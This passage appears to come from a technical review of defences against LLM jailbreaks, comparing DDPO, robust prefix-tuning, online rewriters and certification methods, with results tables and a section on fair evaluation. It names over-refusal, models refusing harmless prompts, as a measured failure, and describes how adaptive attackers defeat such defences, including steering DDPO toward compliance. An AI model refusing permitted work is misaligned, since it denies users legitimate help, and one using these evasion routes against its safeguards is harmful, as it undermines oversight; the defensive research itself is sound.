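$$\mathrm{Score}(l) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim H^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}},\; v \sim H^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}} \left[ \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \right], \qquad N = \arg\min_l \mathrm{Score}(l).$$

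The fraction is the cosine similarity of two activations, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. DDPO uses the layer $N$ with the lowest average similarity. In all five models that Obidov and colleagues tested, similarity starts high, falls to a minimum between 62% and 81% of the way through the layers, and rises again near the last layer.

The score is a rough guide, because it ignores variation within each group. Suppose that in one layer all harmful prompts point one way and all harmless prompts point 30 degrees away from them. The groups are perfectly separate, but the score is 0.87. In another layer, half of each group points in one direction and half at right angles to it. The groups are now indistinguishable, yet the score is only 0.5, so the rule would select this layer over the first. Obidov and colleagues don't report how DDPO performs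 at other layers. Their choice of depth does agree with *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), which places its detectors of malicious requests about two thirds of the way up, where David and Fomin think a linear classifier can most easily make the distinction.

In use, the operator runs each request through the first $N$ layers with an empty placeholder after its last token, hidden from attention. The activation at the last real token, $h_N(x)$, goes into a two-layer network with 512 hidden units, and the network's output fills the placeholder:

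$$e(x) = f_\theta\big(h_N(x)\big).$$

The layers above $N$ then process the request with $e(x)$ in place. The network runs once per request, and $e(x)$ stays in place for the whole answer. If an activation has 4,096 coordinates, the network has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

Training changes only these weights. The loss has a term for harmful prompts and a term for harmless ones,

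$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log p(y_{\text{refuse}} \mid x, e(x))\big] + \lambda_{b}\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[-\log p(y_{\text{help}} \mid x', e(x'))\big],$$

where $y_{\text{refuse}}$ is a set sentence such as "I cannot fulfill this request" and $y_{\text{help}}$ is a helpful answer.

A static prefix can be trained with a similar loss, but it must reduce both terms with the same vectors. In the extreme case, the model's upper layers treat harmful and harmless requests alike, and the vector alone determines the probability of refusal. If the two terms have equal weight, the best static vector sets that probability to 50%, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, for each kind of request. A vector computed from the request can set it to 95% for harmful requests and 5% for harmless ones, which reduces each loss to 0.05.

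Because the vector comes after the request, the keys and values already stored for the request remain valid, so DDPO doesn't have to recompute them, as a new prefix would require. The vector also influences the answer more directly. For the first token, $e(x)$ would be at the output position itself, whereas Yang and Liu's second prefix can affect that position only through attention.

### Results on five models

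Obidov and colleagues trained DDPO with 50 examples of GCG attacks and handwritten jailbreaks. They then tested it on 230 new prompts from each of nine types of harmful input: plain harmful requests, six types of attack that use optimised token strings (including GCG), PAIR, and handwritten jailbreaks. They measured the benign pass rate on 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as one from a student who "bombed" a test and wants help apologising to the professor.

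The first table shows the average attack success rate in per cent. "Static vector" is a control that uses one fixed vector, trained for the same layer and on the same data as DDPO.

| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | Static vector | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.77 | 5.70 | 2.56 | 1.64 | 12.32 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 59.52 | 62.13 | 57.97 | 40.05 | 22.90 | 0.39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.39 | 21.26 | 2.95 | 16.23 | 47.20 | 0.68 |
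| Llama-2-7B | 9.63 | 8.74 | 3.53 | 6.09 | 9.52 | 1.40 |
| OpenChat-7B | 71.20 | 69.28 | 71.40 | 62.85 | 79.32 | 0.97 |

The second gives the benign pass rate, also in per cent.

| Model | No defence | PAT | RPO | DRO | Static vector | DDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.45 | 75.80 | 70.60 | 92.40 | 98.60 | 97.80 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 91.45 | 86.80 | 97.60 | 95.40 | 86.80 | 94.60 |
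| Vicuna-13B | 90.91 | 79.00 | 11.80 | 85.40 | 96.00 | 95.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 69.36 | 68.40 | 70.00 | 76.20 | 70.00 | 93.20 |
| OpenChat-7B | 96.45 | 96.20 | 89.20 | 98.00 | 99.00 | 95.60 |

The difference is greatest on OpenChat, which has little safety training. The static defences barely help there, while DDPO lets through only about 20 of the 2,070 attacks. On Vicuna, RPO stops nearly all attacks, but only because the model refuses nearly everything, including 88% of the harmless prompts. DDPO stops more attacks than RPO and passes 95.80% of the harmless prompts.

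DDPO also has little effect on general knowledge. Models defended with it score between 1.9 points below and 0.2 points above the undefended models on MMLU. The three rival defences lower the score on every model, by 3.2 to 28.7 points. With RPO, Vicuna scores 26.00%, about the score expected from guessing among four options.

The static vector did worse than no defence on three of the five models. Its benign pass rate was at least 96% on all three, so training seems to have produced a vector that favours answering. This is good evidence that DDPO depends on fitting the vector to the request, but it doesn't show that static defences in general must fail. A vector inserted this late has few layers left to act through, and DRO's static vectors, which enter at the input, stopped more attacks on every model except DeepSeek. The static vector may also have been harder to train, and an auxiliary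 network like the one Li and Liang used to stabilise training would have made it a stronger control.

Using five or ten computed vectors instead of one did not consistently help. Average attack success ranged from 0.34% to 1.50% across all models and all three settings.

### Reasons for caution

Obidov and colleagues ran the rival defences themselves, and some of their figures differ sharply from those in other tests. With PAT, the MMLU score of Llama-2-7B fell from 50.21% to 38.11% in their test, but only from 50.5% to 50.2% in Mo and colleagues' test. RPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score by nearly 18 points, while Hong and colleagues, testing newer models, found an average loss of 1.8 points on multiple-choice questions. Mo and colleagues designed PAT and so had a reason to choose settings that favoured it, while Obidov and colleagues, who designed DDPO, had little reason to spend time tuning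 its rivals. The two teams' results for DRO on Vicuna are closer, as both found that it stopped many attacks but let some through.

The undefended models seem to have been tested on different samples of prompts. For example, the table lists 3.12% for one attack on undefended Llama-3, which doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 230, since 7 would be 3.04% and 8 would be 3.48%. This hardly affects a drop from 71% to 1%, but it makes small differences hard to interpret.

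Seven of the nine attack types were absent from training, but only PAIR, which produces fluent prompts, tests generalisation to a substantially different attack. Five of the others use optimised strings, as GCG does, and the sixth is a harmful request with no jailbreak. DDPO did well against PAIR, with attack success rates between 0.43% and 4.35%, compared with up to 97.05% without a defence.

The paper doesn't name the judge that decided whether attacks succeeded. As the earlier calculation showed, if a judge wrongly flags 3% of safe answers, the measured attack success rate for a strong defence cannot be below 1%. DDPO's rates are that low on four of the five models, so the judge must have wrongly flagged very few of DDPO's answers. This may be because DDPO trains the model to give a fixed refusal, which almost any judge would recognise.

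The models are also small and old, released in 2023 and 2024. A newer model with stronger safety training would leave DDPO less room for improvement, but it might represent harmful requests more distinctly.

### Is the vector in effect a harmfulness classifier?

DDPO's training targets suggest that it is. The network receives one activation, and its output has to lead to either a set refusal or a helpful answer. It could do this by scoring how harmful the request looks and using the score to choose between two fixed vectors, one for refusing and one for answering. The frozen upper layers would then produce the refusal sentence from the first vector, or answer the request as usual with the second.

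Several results fit this account. Extra vectors don't help, which is expected if the vector only has to convey a choice between two options. Attack success with DDPO is similar on OpenChat and Llama-3, although undefended OpenChat was about ten times as vulnerable as undefended Llama-3, so the defence seems to depend little on how readily the model refuses by itself.

But DDPO does more than a filter that blocks suspicious requests, because its vector can evidently push the model towards answering as well as towards refusing. Undefended Llama-2 answered only 69.36% of the borderline harmless prompts, and DDPO raised this to 93.20%. A filter in front of the model could not have done that, because the model would still have refused the same prompts. The risk is that the network could mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, and the model could then answer a request it would have refused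 without the defence. On Llama-3, plain harmful requests succeeded 2.61% of the time with DDPO, compared with 1.29% without a defence and zero with each of the three rivals. The DDPO figure is only six prompts out of 230, so the increase may be chance.

One test would be to train an ordinary classifier on the same activations and return the preset refusal whenever it flags a request. Obidov and colleagues did not include this baseline. If it stopped as many attacks as DDPO, the inserted vector's only advantage would be fewer needless refusals. Plotting the vectors for many requests would also help, because two tight clusters would support the classifier explanation.

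If DDPO is a classifier, it may fail on unfamiliar datasets, as Wang and colleagues' probes did. Larger models did not make those probes more reliable. After training on one set of malicious requests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B recognised 29.0% of HarmBench's requests, while one on the 70-billion-parameter version recognised 13.0%. DDPO did much better than these probes on harmless prompts with alarming words, but its task was easier if its harmless training prompts came from the same collections as the test prompts.

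David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, report more encouraging results for probes. They used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, injections and ordinary chat, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a probe ranks a random malicious request above a random harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes scored 81 on HarmBench. The score rose to 91 when the researchers followed the request with a short instruction to classify the input and probed the activation at the end of that instruction. The operator can then remove the instruction from the key-value cache, so it doesn't change the answer the user gets.

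The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the average ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign", so the researchers don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself. They trained on many datasets, whereas Wang and colleagues used one malicious and one harmless set at a time. This may explain part of the difference, though ranking well is also easier than deciding correctly at a fixed threshold. DDPO could use the same technique by taking its input activation after such an instruction, but its training data would probably need more variety than two kinds of jailbreak.

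Like the other defences trained to refuse, DDPO doesn't help with attacks that call for a corrected answer. It also sets its vector once, before the answer begins, so it can't respond to an error that appears partway through.

### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a request that sounds harmful but isn't. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes how it arises: safety training that increases refusals of toxic prompts also tends to increase refusals of harmless prompts that resemble them. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure it alongside the opposite error,

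$$\mathrm{ORR} = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmless prompt}), \qquad \mathrm{HCR} = P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid \text{toxic prompt}),$$

where ORR stands for over-refusal rate and HCR for harmful compliance rate. They tested 21 open models on four datasets. The table shows five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that resemble unsafe requests.

| Model | Over-refusal (%) | Harmful compliance (%) |
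|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated ($r = -0.032$). Qwen made few errors of either kind and Airavata made many of both, so frequent refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. But the correlation compares different models rather than the same model with and without a defence, so it doesn't show that a defence can add refusals without making a model less useful. In Obidov and colleagues' test, RPO made Vicuna safer but nearly useless for borderline prompts.

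The measured refusal rate on harmless prompts depends heavily on the test. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench, 4.22% on XSTest and 2.80% on BOLD. XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts of similar structure, while BOLD consists of largely harmless text openings drawn from Wikipedia. In Obidov and colleagues' test, the undefended model failed to give a helpful answer to 5.55% of harmless prompts. A benign pass rate of 95% therefore means little unless the reader knows which prompts were used, and it can hide uneven treatment. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people.

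A developer also has to decide what counts as a refusal. *SafeConstellations* (2025) distinguishes direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest an alternative without answering the question. If the student who bombed a test asks for an apology letter and the model recommends talking to the professor instead, a judge that searches for refusal phrases would count that reply as an answer. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale that runs from a direct answer to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to judge whether a refusal was unwarranted. Judges seem to agree more on over-refusal than on harm. In Al Hasan and Biswas's study, over-refusal rates were stable across the two judges, but harmful compliance rates differed substantially.

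Over-refusal persists in newer models. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that accept speech, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.80% of spoken requests that seemed harmful but were not. Refusal rates for the same model changed noticeably with the system prompt, and instructions to scrutinise requests more closely sometimes reduced refusals. Text placed before a request can change over-refusal in ways that are hard to predict, which is a good reason to measure it separately for every model a defensive prefix protects.

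### DDPO and robust prefix-tuning compared

Both defences leave the model frozen and respond to the particular input, but they have little else in common.

| | Robust prefix-tuning | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learned in advance | An ordinary prefix, and a flat manifold for each of three layers | A two-layer network |
| Computed for the input | A second prefix of ten positions, in the bottom three layers | One vector at one layer |
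| How | 5 or 10 steps of gradient descent | One pass through the network |
| Labels | Correct class of each training example | Harmful or harmless, with a refusal or a helpful answer as the target |
| Aim of the correction | Return activations to the manifold | Produce a refusal or an answer |
| Route to the output | Attention to positions before the input | A vector placed after the input |

The most important difference is when learning takes place. Yang and Liu solve a new optimisation problem for each batch, with a loss computed from the test inputs. DDPO solves its problem once, in training, and the network then predicts a suitable vector for each request. This prediction takes far less computation than gradient descent, which needs repeated forward and backward passes through part of the model. DDPO adds a few million multiplications and one extra position in the upper layers. Obidov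 and colleagues call the overhead minimal but publish no timings.

Storage is modest in both cases. Yang and Liu's projection matrices for three layers of GPT-2 medium take 12 MB. For a model with 4,096 coordinates per activation, matrices of the same kind would take about 200 MB, while DDPO's network would take roughly 17 MB at the same numerical precision.

Because DDPO is trained with labels for which kinds of request should be refused, it can correct an activation that lies within the manifold of ordinary text, where Yang and Liu's loss is zero. But it has no measure of error during use. If an unfamiliar attack produces an activation unlike any in training, the network still outputs a vector, with no check on whether that vector helped. Yang and Liu's loss would be above zero for such an activation, so the tuning would at least adjust the prefix to reduce it.

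DDPO is therefore similarly adaptive, but it is a different method and not an extension of robust prefix-tuning to text generation. A brief search of one preprint archive found no paper that applies canonical-manifold tuning itself to generated text. The search used only one wording and did not check later papers that cite Yang and Liu's, so such work may exist.

### Updating a defence during use

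DDPO's network stops learning once training ends, whereas the defence in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) keeps learning while people use it. It is designed to counter attackers who slightly reword a refused request and try again. A small language model rewrites every request before it reaches the protected model, so the defence adds no vectors and also works with models that accept only text.

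They first train this rewriter to recover the plain harmful request from its jailbroken version. They then use reinforcement learning to reward rewrites that lead the protected model to refuse harmful requests and to give answers close to a human-written reference for harmless ones. During use, whenever the protected model refuses, the system treats the input as harmful and trains the rewriter to make refusal more likely. The system updates the rewriter every five inputs and includes some of the original training examples so that the rewriter doesn't lose its ability to handle harmless requests.

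An attacker who keeps submitting similar prompts could make the rewriter specialise in just those. To limit this, Kaneko and colleagues split each new gradient $g$ into a part $g^{\parallel}$ along the running average of past gradients and a part $g^{\perp}$ at right angles to it, and update with

$$g' = \lambda g^{\parallel} + g^{\perp}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

If past updates point along the first axis and the new gradient is $(3, 4)$, the update uses $(0.03, 4)$. On Llama 3, removing this step raised attack success by 10.9 points, more than removing any other component.

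The next table shows attack success, measured with the Llama Guard classifier and averaged over four repeated-rewording attacks for GPT-4o mini and five for the other models.

| Protected model | No defence (%) | Fixed rewriter (%) | Rewriter updated in use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67.8 | 42.8 | 27.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 84.4 | 53.6 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.2 | 55.0 | 32.4 |

Updating lowers the attack success rate by a further 15 to 23 points. The remaining success rates are much higher than DDPO's, but the results aren't comparable, partly because Kaneko and colleagues ran the attacks against the defended system.

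On harmless requests, they report perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a reference answer a higher probability. For GPT-4o mini, it was 6.8 without a defence, 5.7 with the fixed rewriter and 5.9 with updating. The requests were ordinary questions and tasks, so these figures show little about over-refusal of borderline ones. This gap is serious because the system treats every refusal as evidence of harm. If the protected model wrongly refuses a question about killing a Python process, the update makes it more likely to refuse similar questions, whereas a successful attack triggers no update.

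The updates also persist from one request to the next. In robust prefix-tuning, a hostile input can affect only the other inputs in its batch, whereas here it can change how the system rewrites later requests from any user. An operator could keep a separate rewriter for each user, but would have to store and train many small models. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that updating even a single rewriter may require too much computation for real-time services.

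## Would the defence hold against an attacker who knows it?

An *adaptive attacker* knows how the defence works and optimises against the defended model. Anyone can do this once the developer has published the code, and a customer who can query a product freely can do something close to it. Most results for defensive prefixes come from an easier test, in which the attacker never sees the defence. When Kaneko and colleagues attacked their rewriter while it was running, between 27% and 35% of the attacks still succeeded.

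### Why prepared attacks overstate protection

Suppose an attacker alters a sentence $s$ to fool an undefended classifier $C$, and a researcher then gives the altered sentence $s_C$ to the defended classifier $D$. Let $A(s)$ be the set of alterations open to the attacker. Since $s_C$ belongs to that set,

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathbb{1}[D(s_C) = y]\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}[D(s') = y]\Big].$$

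The left side is the accuracy the researcher measures, and the right side is the accuracy against an attacker who can try every alteration on $D$ itself. If the attacker has ten alterations for each review, and each fools $D$ with probability 10% independently of the others, the researcher measures 90%. An adaptive attacker needs only one of the ten to work, so accuracy against that attacker is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%.

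Prepared attacks also tend to be fragile. They usually stop as soon as the label flips, so almost any disturbance can flip it back, even one unrelated to the manifold. Some of the accuracy that robust prefix-tuning recovers may come from this fragility. A random second prefix of the same size would have been a useful control.

An attacker gains a good deal by knowing the trained prompt of a frozen model. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, and found that the strongest attacks were almost always prepared with the victim's own prompt. They attacked images, but as with a prefix defence, the weights are public and the prompt is the only thing the attacker might not have.

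### What attackers of the two prefix defences knew

In their main text, Yang and Liu do not describe any attack optimised against the classifier with its second prefix in place. The accuracies they report, including the 85.72% under universal triggers, are therefore upper limits on accuracy under an adaptive attack.

Obidov and colleagues assume a stronger attacker who knows the model's weights. They don't say whether this attacker also knows the small network that computes the defensive vector, and they don't describe any attack optimised with that network running. PAIR comes closest because it revises each request in response to the model's answers. It was partly adaptive if those answers came from the defended model, but the paper doesn't say whether they did.

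An adaptive attacker against robust prefix-tuning would probably look for an alteration that flips the label while keeping the activation on the canonical manifold, where the loss is zero. Text is discrete, so the attacker may not find a sentence that does exactly this. The second prefix also depends on the other inputs in the batch, but an attacker who can submit several inputs at once controls some of those too.

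DDPO looks easier to study from outside because its network has no tuning loop and no randomness, so an attacker with a copy can calculate its output exactly. The attacker has to make a harmful request resemble a harmless one at a single layer. The network would then insert a vector that steers the model towards answering, which could leave it more compliant than it would be with no defence, though nobody seems to have tested this.

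Static prefixes have a mixed record. The DefensiveTokens paper tested attacks optimised against its vectors, and these succeeded far more often than attacks with fixed wording. Mo and colleagues report that PAT reduces the success rate of advanced attacks to nearly 0% when the attacker does not know the prefix. Even that weaker result varies between studies. They measured a 1% success rate for PAIR on Vicuna-7B with PAT, whereas Obidov and colleagues measured 46.52% on Vicuna-13B. Zhou and colleagues claim that RPO resists unknown jailbreaks as well as those used in training. By "unknown" they mean attacks the defender had not seen, so the claim does not cover attackers who have seen the defence.

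### What happened to image defences that adapt at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine image-classifier defences that run an iterative procedure on each input before classifying it. Their attacker knew the defence and all its parameters, but not the state of any random number generator. If a defence processed images in batches, the attacker could influence either one image or the whole batch.

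One of the nine defences was the closed-loop control method of Chen, Li and Zhang, which is the basis for interpreting robust prefix-tuning as control. The test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and let the attacker change each colour value by at most 2 steps out of 255. Chen and colleagues had reported 50% accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues trained their own version, because no trained model was available and some settings were undocumented, and got 34.5% with attacks prepared against the undefended network. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when the same kind of attack took the correction into account, and to 5.6% under a stronger attack. The undefended network scored zero, so the control method kept a small advantage, but it needed 59 times as much computing time per image.

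Chen and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks on their method were infeasible because the attacker would have to steer the corrections towards zero, and because the gradients through the tuning process were too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues reject both points. A defence can apply a large correction and still give the wrong label, and approximate gradients are enough for an attack.

Most of the other defences did no better. The table shows six of the nine, with the percentage accuracy of each under attack. In every row except the first, the attacker could make changes of up to 8 steps out of 255.

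| What the defence does for each image | Reported | Re-tested | Same model without it | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects activations by closed-loop control | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59 times |
| Adjusts the image until two distorted copies get similar predictions | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518 times |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176 times |
| Adjusts the image until a detector accepts it | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40 times |
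| Adjusts the image to raise the classifier's confidence | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8 times |
| Passes features through a layer that settles to a stable state | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2 times |

Four of the nine defences made an already robust model weaker. The generative model had the largest real gain, from zero to 33.7%, but static models trained on adversarial examples do considerably better and add no computing time. The confidence method could hardly have worked, because raising a classifier's confidence in its prediction doesn't change the prediction.

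Some of the inflated figures arose because a popular attack program returns the original image whenever it fails to find a successful alteration. If the underlying model is fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images passed to the defence are therefore clean. For the method in the last row, transferring this program's output gave 60.9%, but transferring images altered as far as the rules allowed gave 52.2%, slightly below the model with no defence. Text evaluation results can be inflated in the same way if they count sentences that the attack program left unaltered.

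The 5.6% figure does not carry over to robust prefix-tuning. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow a gradient in tiny steps, whereas a sentence changes one word or character at a time. Yang and Liu's correction is also coarser, since it works through a single short prefix. Only an experiment could show whether their classifier is harder or easier to attack than the image network.

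The reason for the drop does carry over. Both methods minimise a distance that needs no label, so an attacker with a copy of the defence can compute the same distance. Both worked best against attacks prepared without taking the correction into account. Text attackers also have some freedom that image attackers lack, because a jailbreak need not stay close to any original sentence as long as it still obtains the harmful answer. Many text attacks search by trial and error, which works even when gradients are useless.

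*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve published defences for language models and found that adaptive attacks defeated most of them. Most of the twelve had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### Certifying a classifier by a vote

A tested defence can always fall to a better attack. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed on a given input, whatever the attacker knows. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The operator makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each one, and returns the label with the most votes:

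$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the top label has a share of at least $p_A$ and every other label has at most $p_B$, the vote cannot change for any alteration shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified distance is 0.64.

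Distances of this kind suit pixels. For text, an operator can use random hiding of words as the noise. Take a review of $n$ words and let each copy show only $k$ of them, chosen at random, with a blank in place of every other word. An attacker who replaces $r$ words can affect only the copies that show at least one of those words, and their share is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

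With two labels, the winner is safe if $p_A - \Delta > 1/2$. Suppose each copy of a 20-word review shows four words, and "positive" gets 85% of the votes. Replacing one word can affect 20% of the copies, so "positive" keeps at least 65% and the certificate holds. Replacing two words can affect 36.8%, so "positive" is guaranteed only 48.2% and the certificate fails.

This argument does not depend on how the classifier works. A prefix-tuned model can therefore supply the votes, and so can one with Yang and Liu's second prefix, provided the operator tunes that prefix separately for each copy. If the copies shared a batch, a replaced word in some of them could change the common prefix, and with it the labels of copies that hide the word, so the proof would no longer hold. Separate tuning is slow: at the 23 extra milliseconds per review calculated earlier for SST-2, a thousand votes would add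 23 seconds or more. The classifier must also label each copy with most of the review missing. The certificate covers only replaced words, so it does not apply to a trigger that adds words, and a paraphrase usually replaces far too many words to be covered.

### Certificates for free text

Voting requires a small set of possible outputs, but a thousand noisy copies of a request for a letter of complaint might produce a thousand different letters. The operator could instead hold a vote on each token. If every vote had a certified margin, the whole answer would be certified, since each token would follow from the same preceding text. But if each vote independently has a 99% chance of a large enough margin, only about 5% of 300-token answers would be certified, and each answer would take 300,000 runs of the model at a thousand copies per token. The guarantee would also be stricter than necessary,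 because it fixes the exact wording.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certifies a yes-or-no property instead of the wording. Its method, *erase-and-check*, uses a filter that labels requests harmful or harmless. To guard against an added suffix of up to $d$ tokens, the operator checks the full request, then erases tokens one at a time from the end, checking after each, until $d$ tokens are gone. If the filter flags any version, the system treats the request as harmful. When an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the checked versions is the original request, so the attack cannot succeed if the filter flags that original.

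The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 50-token input and a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the system makes 21 checks. If the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, it makes 811, and guarding against three tokens at arbitrary positions takes 20,876. Each check is also another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% chance per check and independent errors, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless requests. Erasing words can also make a harmless request look harmful. For example, removing the last three words of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill", which is much more alarming. The certificate doesn't cover rewording, a long cover story or an instruction hidden in a document. It also applies only to the filter's decision, so a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise in plain form goes through with or without an attack.

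A prefix defence can benefit from this certificate in two ways. The filter is an ordinary classifier with one output position, so a developer can build it by prefix-tuning a frozen model. Alternatively, the operator could run the defended chat model on each shortened request and refuse if any run ends in a refusal. On Llama-3 with DDPO, 2.61% of plain harmful requests succeeded. If all the others ended in refusals, and the model always chose its most probable token, no short suffix could raise the success rate on those requests above 2.61%. This would take 21 runs of the model per request and probably cause many more needless refusals.

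Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify the output instead of the input. They consider a model deployed for one purpose, such as answering medical questions, and limit the probability that it produces text from outside that domain. Alongside the main model $L$, the operator runs a guide model $G$, which has learned only from text within the domain and never sees the user's request. The system draws an answer $y$ from $L$ and releases it only if

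$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le k\,|y|,$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens and $k$ is a limit that the operator sets. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to $T$ times, and then declines. An answer that fails the test never appears. One that passes has probability at most $2^{k|y|} G(y)$ on each try, and so

$$P(y \mid x) \le T\, 2^{k|y|}\, G(y) \quad \text{for every request } x .$$

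The right side does not contain $x$, so nothing the attacker writes can raise it. Suppose $k = 4$ and $T = 4$. A jailbroken model gives each token of a 20-token harmful answer probability 1/2, while the guide gives each about 1/1,024. The ratio is 9 bits per token, above the limit of 4, so the system rejects the answer. The bound for that text is $4 \times 2^{80} \times 2^{-200} = 2^{-118}$. A proper medical answer might get probability 1/2 per token from the model and 1/16 from the guide. Its ratio would be 3 bits per token, so it would pass.

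The bound applies to each exact text separately. There are about $2^{299}$ sequences of 20 tokens over a vocabulary of 32,000, and if $2^{118}$ of them were harmful and each had the bound above, the sum of those bounds would no longer rule anything out. Coherent harmful texts are far fewer than all 20-token sequences, but nobody can list them, so the certificate is strongest as a statement about particular outputs. It also suits narrow services better than general assistants, because a guide trained on everything a general assistant discusses would give dangerous chemistry a fair probability too. A translation that drops a "not" is still within the domain, so it passes the test. The operator has to run a second model and make repeated attempts, and the user has to wait for the whole answer because the test needs all of it.

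The main model can be any model, including a frozen one with a static prefix or DDPO's computed vector. The guarantee would come from the guide and the release rule, and would be just as strong without the prefix. None of these three methods proves anything about a prefix by itself. A prefix can at most improve the filter or reduce the number of answers the release rule has to reject.

### How to run a fair test

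Until there are stronger proofs, operators have to rely on experiments, and the image results indicate how to run them. The attacker should have the frozen model, the prefix or network, the reference manifold and the training procedure, with only random seeds kept secret. For robust prefix-tuning, the attacker should also be able to fill part of a batch. It is also useful to test a weaker attacker who can only query the service, because most real misuse resembles this. Croce and colleagues recommend testing every defence with several kinds of attack: ones transferred from the undefended model, ones that use only the output, and ones optimised against the full defence. An optimised attack should be at least as strong as a transferred one. If it is weaker, the attack is flawed, and the researcher has to improve it before crediting the defence.

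The controls matter as much as the attacks. Croce and colleagues compared each defence with the same model without its test-time step, and so found that four of the defences weakened the model. A test of a prefix defence needs that comparison and one with a random or fixed prefix of the same size. A test of DDPO also needs a comparison with a plain classifier on the same activations.

The test should also give attackers enough attempts. The attacks that Kaneko and colleagues studied use each response to guide the next try, so allowing only one try per request would understate their strength. Researchers should report success against the number of queries, up to several hundred, and limit attackers by queries rather than computing time. Robust prefix-tuning made classification 3 to 9 times slower, so under a time limit attackers would get fewer attempts and the defence would look stronger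 just because it is slow. Researchers should also test many requests. DDPO stopped all 230 attacks of some types, but at 95% confidence this is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.3% for those same prepared attacks. A thousand attacks without a success would lower that limit to 0.3%.

People should test the judge on answers the defended model gives under the new attacks, and have it compare each answer with the attacker's original aim. For planted instructions and altered source texts, the judge should also assess whether the user got the right translation or summary.

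Harmless requests should be tested in the same run as the attacks, with the same settings. Otherwise, someone could report attack results from a strict configuration and harmless-request results from a milder one. The harmless requests should include ordinary tasks, questions that only sound dangerous, and requests sent in the same batch as hostile ones or soon after them. The last group would show whether one user's attack worsens another's answer.

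Finally, the test should allow long answers. A test that stops after fifty tokens can record a refusal and miss the compliance that follows it, and it cannot detect a prefix whose influence fades later in the answer. Researchers could let the model write up to 2,000 tokens, have the judge read the whole answer, and record where the first harmful or wrong passage begins. They should repeat some attacks late in a long conversation, and others with the opening of a compliant answer already written. Counting the tokens in every reply takes almost no extra work and would also catch attacks meant only to make the model write more.
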